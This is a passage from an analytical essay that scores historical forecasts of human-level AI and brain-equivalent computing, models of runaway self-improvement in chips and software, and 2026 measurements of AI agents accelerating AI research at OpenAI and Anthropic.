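| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer, about 2030 |

Over about 25 years, the expected date slipped by about 45 years. If computing power doubles every two years, the hundredfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds only 13 years, while the drop in the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about three million, adds 43. Faster progress in the 1990s offset part of this delay. Moravec had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, then one on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories, but nobody funded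 either.

Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer capable of 10¹³ operations per second by 2010. The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹² by 1997, and several had passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s.

### When $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing

Counting the brain's connections usually gives a higher figure than scaling up the retina. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit, because the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly, and took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower limit. Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection.

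Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough estimate. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also used the Landauer limit to set a ceiling, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a better-designed program might need much less computation than the brain uses.

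Some biologists think even these figures could be too low. *The Singularity*, a special report for IEEE Spectrum magazine (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspects that genes, hormones and other processes also compute. If so, the brain's total computing power might be many orders of magnitude higher.

The table shows when a graphics card with a list price under $1,000 reached each level, or would reach it at the long-run rate of one doubling every 2.5 years. Later rows use lower-precision numbers, as AI software does.

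| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Date for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec, 1970s | 2008 (32-bit numbers) |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, mid-1980s; Carlsmith's low end | 2017 (32-bit) |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 2018 (16-bit) |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | about 2025 (4-bit) |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | about 2036 (4-bit) |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper limit; Carlsmith's high end | about 2042 (4-bit) |

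With 16-bit numbers throughout, the last three dates become roughly 2030, 2041 and 2047. The price leaves out the rest of the computer, but Moravec's forecast for 10¹⁴ was still about right because $1,000 in 1997 was worth about $1,560 in 2018. Kurzweil's formula gives 2023 for his higher figure, but a $999 card of 2025 was still 22 times too slow to reach it, even at 4-bit precision.

These dates are generous, because graphics cards reach such speeds only on tasks that suit them, whereas Moravec counted general-purpose instructions. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 gigahertz, completes about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, about 1/300 of his target.

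Memory is even further behind. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had for decades, but the card that reached 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2018 had 11,000 megabytes, about 1/9,000 of that amount. Carlsmith warns that a computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough, so a count of operations alone cannot show that a particular machine matches a brain.

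Because computing now improves more slowly, errors in the brain estimate also shift the predicted date further. When price-performance doubled every year, as in the late 1990s, a tenfold error moved the date by 3.3 years. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the same error moves it by more than eight years, and Carlsmith's range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers about 33 years.

### Vinge's forecast and his sign of failure

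In the original version of his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his forecast "largely on this trend" in hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range of years because, as he noted, AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge dropped the word "largely" in a revised version, but in both versions he expected software to take longer than hardware. He thought developers would probably need many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He mentioned that developers could make do with less hardware by accepting a mind that thought very slowly, but he considered this far-fetched.

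Vinge also dated his sign of failure: hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s, because design could not be automated, if single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed or if philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, but a minority thought that the computers of the time might be up to ten billion times too weak to match the brain. That would put the brain at around 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith later gave less than a 10 percent chance that about this much computing power was necessary.

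Clock speeds did level off around 2005, close to when Vinge had suggested, but the cause was heat. Design software kept up with the growing complexity of chips, and transistor counts and price-performance continued to rise, so the failure Vinge described did not happen.

The absence of a hardware slowdown caused by design complexity is only weak evidence for Vinge's forecast. Laying out a chip does not require a humanlike mind, since engineers can divide it into blocks and reuse them. Design software could have kept improving even if neurons computed billions of times more than Moravec assumed. Vinge's test could also have led people to dismiss the singularity for the wrong reason. Anyone who looked only at clock speeds in 2005 might have done so, but those speeds had stalled because chips overheated, which has no bearing on how much a neuron computes.

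### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software would delay the singularity beyond Kurzweil's date of 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning, creating software with human-level intelligence requires understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. All three depend on knowledge that grows slowly and irregularly, and the better scientists understand the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

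Even copying a brain would require knowing how its parts behave. An article covered in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* compares a brain scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not be enough to simulate flight.

Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate of how long it would take to work out all the interactions among the parts of a system if the speed of the work grew as in Moore's law. For 2 million neurons of the visual cortex, the answer was about 10 million years. Pairs of neurons alone would need only about 40 doublings, so such a large figure must come from interactions among larger groups. But Koch also pointed out that engineers understand complex circuits by dividing them into modules, and that if the brain is modular too, most of the possible interactions do not matter.

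In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book he was attacking. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer the criticism that hardware was improving exponentially while software was "stuck in the mud". He had already said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that the software would come from a grand project to reverse-engineer the brain, like the one that sequenced the human genome.

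His most interesting argument is about the size of the brain's design. In his earlier reply to Kelly, Kurzweil estimates that the human genome, without its repetitions, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. Since the genome contains the plan for the brain, that plan must be about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The estimate limits how long the plan can be, but does not show how hard it is to find. A short program can take decades to discover, and cells supply much of the machinery that turns the genome into a brain.

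AI developers eventually succeeded without a detailed understanding of the brain, by borrowing the rough idea of a network of neurons and training such networks on huge amounts of text and images. Allen and Greaves may have been right about the slow pace of brain science, but it did not delay AI as they expected. AI Impacts had already noted that they offered no measurements showing that AI progress would be too slow. Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, but right that a compact design could be enough. The program that defines a large language model can fit in a few thousand lines, while the numbers it learns in training can fill hundreds of billions of bytes.

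Moore was skeptical of the singularity too. He said in the IEEE Spectrum report that it was unlikely to happen, "at least for a long time". He admitted that he did not know why he felt that way, but suggested that humans do much more than think. They can manipulate things with their fingers, for example, and he could not see how machines would close that gap even if they became intellectually superior. Moravec also ranked physical skills among the hardest for computers. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. But he expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2050.

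### The computing needed for training

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, objected in the same report that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on a brain's size or algorithms. The parity argument leaves out training. It relies on the brain's operations per second, which suggest how much computing a trained mind needs to run, but training takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

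Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A $1,000 machine running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's estimate for a human brain, would need more than 6,000 years to do the same training. Moravec partly foresaw this problem in 1998, when he suggested that factories would train programs on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and copy the results into millions of robots. The computers that trained GPT-4 ran for about three months at some 25,000 times his estimate for a brain.

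Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, rebuilt the argument around training in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model asks when someone will be able to afford to train an AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It has three parts:

1. Biology supplies several guesses at how much computation the training will take. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 years, about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in all. This is the low anchor. The high anchor, about 10⁴¹, covers all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals during evolution. Cotra gave most weight to intermediate estimates, which start from a network about as powerful as a brain and work out how much training it would need.
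2. The affordable amount grows in three ways. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.
3. The model then gives, for each year, the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount. That probability reached 50 percent around 2050.

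This method clearly improves on Moravec's because it includes the computation needed to create the software and makes its uncertainty explicit. But the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted.

In 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach, arguing that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first of these. Yudkowsky also saw no reason why an AI should need as many operations as a brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work in a few slow steps with an enormous number of parts, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. He compared the method to noting that a brain uses 20 watts and then predicting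 human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

The comparison is too harsh, since more computing power helps to train better AI and more electricity alone does not. But Cotra's inputs have since turned out much as Yudkowsky's criticism would suggest. Her assumption about hardware matches the long-run rate for AI chips, but she assumed much too little progress in algorithms. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months.

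Correcting that error alone moves the date from 2050 to 2036. Cotra's assumptions imply about 27 doublings between 2025 and 2050, with 10 from cheaper hardware, 10 from better algorithms and 7 from higher spending. If algorithms double their efficiency every eight months and the other two rates stay the same, the 27 doublings take about 11 years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### Scoring the forecasts

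By December 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They were still unreliable at many whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and by Anthropic's figures of November 2026, the best agent matched a professional's work on 41 percent of them. Robots were still far less dexterous than people. Whether human-level AI has arrived therefore depends on which abilities count, but the forecasts about hardware are easier to check.

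| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second | By 2010 | Right, and reached years early |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open, and plausible |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 | By 2030 | Right for arithmetic, far off for memory |
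| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer with 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Right (2005) |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer with 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Right (2018) |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI | 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Wrong by a factor of more than 20 |
| Brooks, 2008: no human-level AI | Before 2030 | Open |
| Hofstadter, 2008: probably no singularity | For a couple of centuries | Open, but looks much too late |
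| Allen and Greaves, 2011: no singularity | By 2045 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020: even odds of AI that transforms the world | About 2050 | Open, but probably too late |

The proponents forecast supercomputers very well. Their record on intelligence is less clear, partly because the most important dates are still a few years away. Bostrom was also more cautious than his paper's title suggests. He warned in the original paper that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

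If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date for partly wrong reasons. By his own estimate, $1,000 will not buy enough computing to match the brain until the mid-2030s, and the software did not come from brain scans. AI came as early as it did because companies stopped waiting for cheap hardware. In 1998 Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when real people were so inexpensive. He overlooked how much copying, an idea he had described himself, would change that calculation. A company can spread the cost of training a model over hundreds of millions of users. In 2025 buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips, comparable to the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money, so the huge project he had imagined in the 1970s did happen.

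Moravec's main argument has held up better than Kurzweil's. He said that the pace of AI depended on the supply of computing power, and the largest advances came once developers could use far more of it. He was also mostly right about the order in which machines would master skills, since theorem-proving came before hand-eye coordination. Conversation is the main exception. He expected social interaction to be among the last skills machines mastered, but chatbots became fluent well before robots became dexterous.

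Some of the sceptics' reasons have also held up better than others. Allen and Greaves could still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045, but a lack of brain science would not be the reason. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought intelligence was far more complex than singularity writers believed, but said in 2023 that the new language models had shaken his beliefs. Moore gave no date, and his doubts about physical skill remain reasonable.

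The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most useful sceptical forecast, because he named testable abilities. In the IEEE Spectrum report he wrote that a general AI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. Within about fifteen years machines had far surpassed a four-year-old's language, and they can now name most objects in a photograph. They still lack a six-year-old's dexterity, and researchers disagree about how well they understand people. Brooks strongly suspected that human-level AI would not arrive before 2030, while in the same report Vinge stood by his claim that he would be surprised if the singularity came after that year.

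## From intelligent machines to a runaway in computing power

Human engineers have produced every doubling of Moore's law so far, with brains that work no faster than they did in 1965. If machines could do the engineers' work, each new generation of chips would also speed up the designers of the next one. Several writers have concluded that progress would then keep accelerating. Whether that would happen depends mainly on how much of the work speeds up along with the chips, and on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

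### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the argument in *Staring into the Singularity*, a 1996 essay that Hutter quotes. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The total is

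2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, end about a day and a half before the fourth year does, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining time. If the engineers moved to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling, they would reach infinite computing power after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, years. Hutter remarks that Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the usual slowdown.

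The general condition for such a runaway is simple. Let I be the speed of the computers, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = c · Iᵖ

where c is a constant. If p = 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Only if p exceeds 1 does I become infinite at a finite date, because the solution is then

I(t) = I₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^(1/(p−1)), with t\* = 1 / ((p − 1) · c · I₀^(p−1))

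In Yudkowsky's scenario, p = 2 because each year of work raises the speed by a fixed percentage, which contributes one factor of I, and the engineers do I years of work per calendar year, which contributes another. The table shows how much the growth depends on p when it starts at one doubling every two years.

| p | Thousandfold gain (years) | Millionfold gain (years) | Infinity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
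| 0.8 | 43 | 214 | never |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 1.1 | 14 | 22 | 29 |
| 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Physical limits would stop any real process long before infinity, so the thousandfold column matters more than the last one.

### Which versions need Moore's law

The feedback argument is older than Yudkowsky's essay, and its best-known form does not mention chips. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Moore published his first forecast the same year, but Good's argument would work equally well if hardware stopped improving, as long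 as better designs remained to be found.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 and identified its key premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that, among machines of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence leads to a proportional increase in the intelligence of the machines they can design. His argument does not depend on Moore's law either.

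The argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) does depend on falling hardware prices. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, imagined spending a fixed sum each year on additional machine researchers, who join the human ones. The larger this community, the faster it increases the amount of research a dollar buys. Its growth is proportional to the square of its size, so p = 2 again. Yudkowsky's 1996 version depends on Moore's law most directly, because it takes the historical doubling time and changes only the speed of the engineers.

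Hutter calls Yudkowsky's scenario a speed explosion and Good's an intelligence explosion. A speed explosion does not require any machine to be cleverer than a human engineer, which makes it easier to calculate and to criticise.

### The exchange of September 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*), and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform humanity. On 18 September, Hanson quoted the passage about shrinking doubling times and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth (Hanson 1998, *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*).

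Hanson then asked what speeds up hardware progress. If it is the total thinking of humanity and its computers, the theory is hard to reconcile with history, because the population grew for centuries while computing hardware did not improve. If it is only the thinking that goes into hardware research, doubling times should have shortened in proportion to the number of researchers, and Hanson believed they had not. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would make progress twice as fast, but he had no data on this and asked whether anyone else did.

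Damien Sullivan (1998) objected to Yudkowsky's description of past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have designed the chips of the time without the earlier ones. This feedback loop had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next stage should be explosive instead.

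Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument. He wrote that, as an actual scenario, it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nobody could justify extending the 18-month doubling forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He still considered the scenario a pessimistic estimate, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that are better rather than just faster. He believed in a singularity because he was confident that he could build such a mind himself, not because of chip trends.

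Hanson answered that a scenario can serve as a lower bound only if its author defends it against claims that it is too optimistic in other ways. He was right, because leaving out nanotechnology makes an estimate more cautious but does not compensate for an error about how research effort turns into faster chips.

### Using computers and running on them

Ten years later, during another debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky answered Sullivan's point, which others had since repeated. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he compares two investors. One earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. The bond technically increases this investor's income, but only once, from $100,000 to $100,500. The other reinvests the interest, so every gain raises future gains, and wealth grows exponentially.

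To find out which investor the chip industry resembles, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have their computers replaced with models from ten years earlier, or with models from ten years in the future but without any of the future's knowledge. He guessed that the doubling time would change little, perhaps from 18 months to 19 in the first case and to 17 in the second, because computers were not what held the engineers back.

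If the engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips they design, the result would be very different. Chips from six doublings in the future would let them work 64 times as fast. With y for the years of work they have experienced, and suitable units, the equation is

dy/dt = eʸ, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

which becomes infinite at time C. Obstacles would also look smaller from outside. Suppose such engineers had started at human speed in 2008 and, after twelve years of experienced work, got stuck on a problem that took ten more years to solve. By then they would have been running 256 times as fast, and the ten-year delay would have lasted two weeks of calendar time.

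Yudkowsky again said none of this would really happen, and that Moore's law was a distraction that could not predict when AI would arrive. One reader objected that engineers could not have simulated modern chips on 1998 computers. Yudkowsky replied that clusters of old machines would probably be enough to check a design, though perhaps not to simulate the physics of new transistors. Hanson complained in the comments that the model left out factors that even the simplest standard growth models include. Two of them, the rising difficulty of research and the need for physical equipment, can be added to the model.

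### What harder research does to the loop

Economists eventually produced the figures Hanson had asked for. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity in the semiconductor industry was falling by about 6.8 percent a year.

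People often cite this result as an argument against a runaway, and its effect on p can be calculated. The period from 1971 to 2014 contains 21.5 two-year doublings. If the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold over that time, it rose by about 14 percent per doubling, and so grew in proportion to I^0.19. The percentage growth rate of I is then proportional to research effort divided by I^0.19.

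Now suppose, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, that research effort rises in direct proportion to the speed of the computers. This gives

dI/dt ∝ I × I × I^(−0.19) = I^1.81

so p falls only from 2 to about 1.8. In the step-by-step version, the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of one, the third takes 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the total rises from 4 years to 4.7. Harder research by itself delays infinity by about eight months.

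The philosopher David Thorstad draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and replacing human anglers with machines does not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the pond. He adds that even a slight fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But the researchers' speed compounds too. After twenty doublings, the next doubling would take about 15 times as much work, while the researchers would work a million times as fast. Thorstad's argument would succeed if difficulty rose much more steeply in future than it did between 1971 and 2014. That is quite possible as transistors approach atomic size, but the historical figure does not show it.

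The same figures explain why the loop that Sullivan described never ran away. Suppose that faster computers raise research effort in proportion to Iˢ. Then p = 0.81 + s, and a runaway requires s to exceed 0.19. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years ahead, about a hundred times as fast, would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17, which makes s about 0.01 and p about 0.8. With a fixed number of engineers, progress would slow down, and the industry kept to its schedule by hiring more of them. For faster computers alone to cause a runaway, a hundredfold increase in speed would have to cut the doubling time from 18 months to about seven. Moravec's observation that cheap workstations sped up chip design suggests that Yudkowsky's guess was too low, but nobody has reported an effect nearly that large.

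### Factories run at the speed of machines and chemistry

The uploads in Yudkowsky's essay also have robots and sensors that speed up along with their minds. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because much of chip making is physical work. An advanced factory takes roughly two to four years to build, and a wafer takes around three months to go through it. Engineers find many problems only by making chips and measuring them.

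How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace physical work. Suppose it partly can, and that research effort depends equally on thinking and equipment, but only the thinking speeds up. A fourfold speed-up in thinking then doubles research effort, so s = ½ and p = 1.3. The runaway still happens, but a thousandfold gain takes more than eight years instead of about three.

If instead one of the two years behind each doubling goes to construction and testing that nobody can speed up, successive doublings take 2, 1½, 1¼ and 1⅛ years, and never less than one. Ten doublings take about 12 years instead of 20. Growth approaches an ordinary exponential only twice as fast as before, and even infinitely fast engineers could not exceed that rate. Thorstad makes this point using the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the whole.

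One reply is that better simulations might replace some experiments. Engineers with a subjective century to plan a factory would also presumably waste less time building it. Hutter expects production to speed up too, as machines in factories build better machines from blueprints that the fast minds supply. This is plausible up to a point, but the mass of robot arms and the duration of chemical reactions limit how fast a factory can work. A hardware loop would therefore probably accelerate until physical work took up most of each cycle. How much faster that would be than today's pace is an engineering question that cannot be settled from the 2 + 1 + ½ series.

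### Does more intelligence keep paying off?

Other critics dispute Good's argument rather than Yudkowsky's, doubting that cleverer machines would be proportionally better at designing machines. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this case in a 2018 post for the blog of CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Chess computers' Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth and too slow for an intelligence explosion.

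The mathematics is right, but chess is weak evidence for it. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains points steadily is therefore raising its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who also doubts that there will be a singularity, notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale one chooses. Chess ratings cannot settle whether machine design has diminishing returns, because that depends on how much sooner the next improvement arrives.

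Walsh's own objections vary in strength. He argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce a mind. It is weaker against a speed explosion that starts from machines as able as human engineers, because human engineers have designed every chip so far. Yudkowsky agrees that a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in 95, which is why he found mere speed uninteresting.

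Walsh also points out that a machine could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever exceeding a fixed limit. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles. Yudkowsky applied the same series to the time per doubling, where repeated halving gives infinite growth in a finite time. Both results follow from what is assumed to halve, so neither is evidence about which will happen.

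Walsh considers one of the strongest objections to be that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, he wrote, but people had made every improvement to deep learning. That was true in 2016. By 2026 AI agents were writing much of the code for new AI systems and running many of the experiments, so the objection now depends on how much these agents contribute.

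Thorstad would still insist that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he has a good example of a forecast that lacked it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population fitted a hyperbolic curve, which they calculated would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. When that date came, a little over eight billion people were alive. Population growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the forecast because families chose to have fewer children, and the earlier figures showed no sign of this.

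### A runaway in software alone

If factories slow the loop down, AI systems might avoid that delay by improving the software that runs on existing chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the effect of delays with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 further splits, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, the pace of self-improvement depends both on how much further improvement each gain leads to and on how long that improvement takes to arrive. A new chip design may take years to improve AI systems, but a better training method can do so within weeks.

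But software research needs computers as well as ideas. Researchers test ideas by training AI models, so a million brilliant researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. The debate of 2025 and 2026 over a software-only runaway is largely about how far better thinking can make up for scarce computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data from four AI companies. Researchers' labour substituted easily for computing power in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models.

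Those who expect a runaway argue that able researchers run fewer wasted experiments, test ideas on small models first, and find more efficient algorithms, so that each experiment needs less computing power. Those who doubt it reply that some improvements only show up at full scale, and that the largest experiments keep growing. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes a similar limit within the research work itself, when coding becomes fast but other tasks do not. If those other tasks took half of researchers' time and nothing can replace them, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

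*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) contains some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models to more secure systems, and the computing power assigned to training experiments on those models fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models expanded enough to make up about 85 percent of the loss, so researchers evidently had plenty of uses for spare chips. But this does not show how much faster they would have progressed with more chips, which is the central question in the debate.

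### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI's September report mostly measures activity. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI warned that its supply of computing had also grown and that the pace of progress would probably not keep up with these figures. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

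Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents finish a researcher's task without help. EconoTimes reported the following results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the task. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

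These percentages come from real work, which makes them more useful than benchmark scores. But they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and that selection may have changed between March and October. They are also a poor measure of the overall speed of research, which can depend on the tasks that agents fail.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue against forecasts of an imminent runaway. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's benchmark results gives almost 27 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam's estimates from company data are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is too large for benchmark horizons to serve as a measure of real research ability. Some of the gap may come from tasks no one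 could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. An agent that often fails can also still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

To measure the speed of progress, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The central measurement was an index combining many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80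 percent of the current acceleration.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

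A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to three, and widens the range to two to three because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
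2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments does not speed up, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

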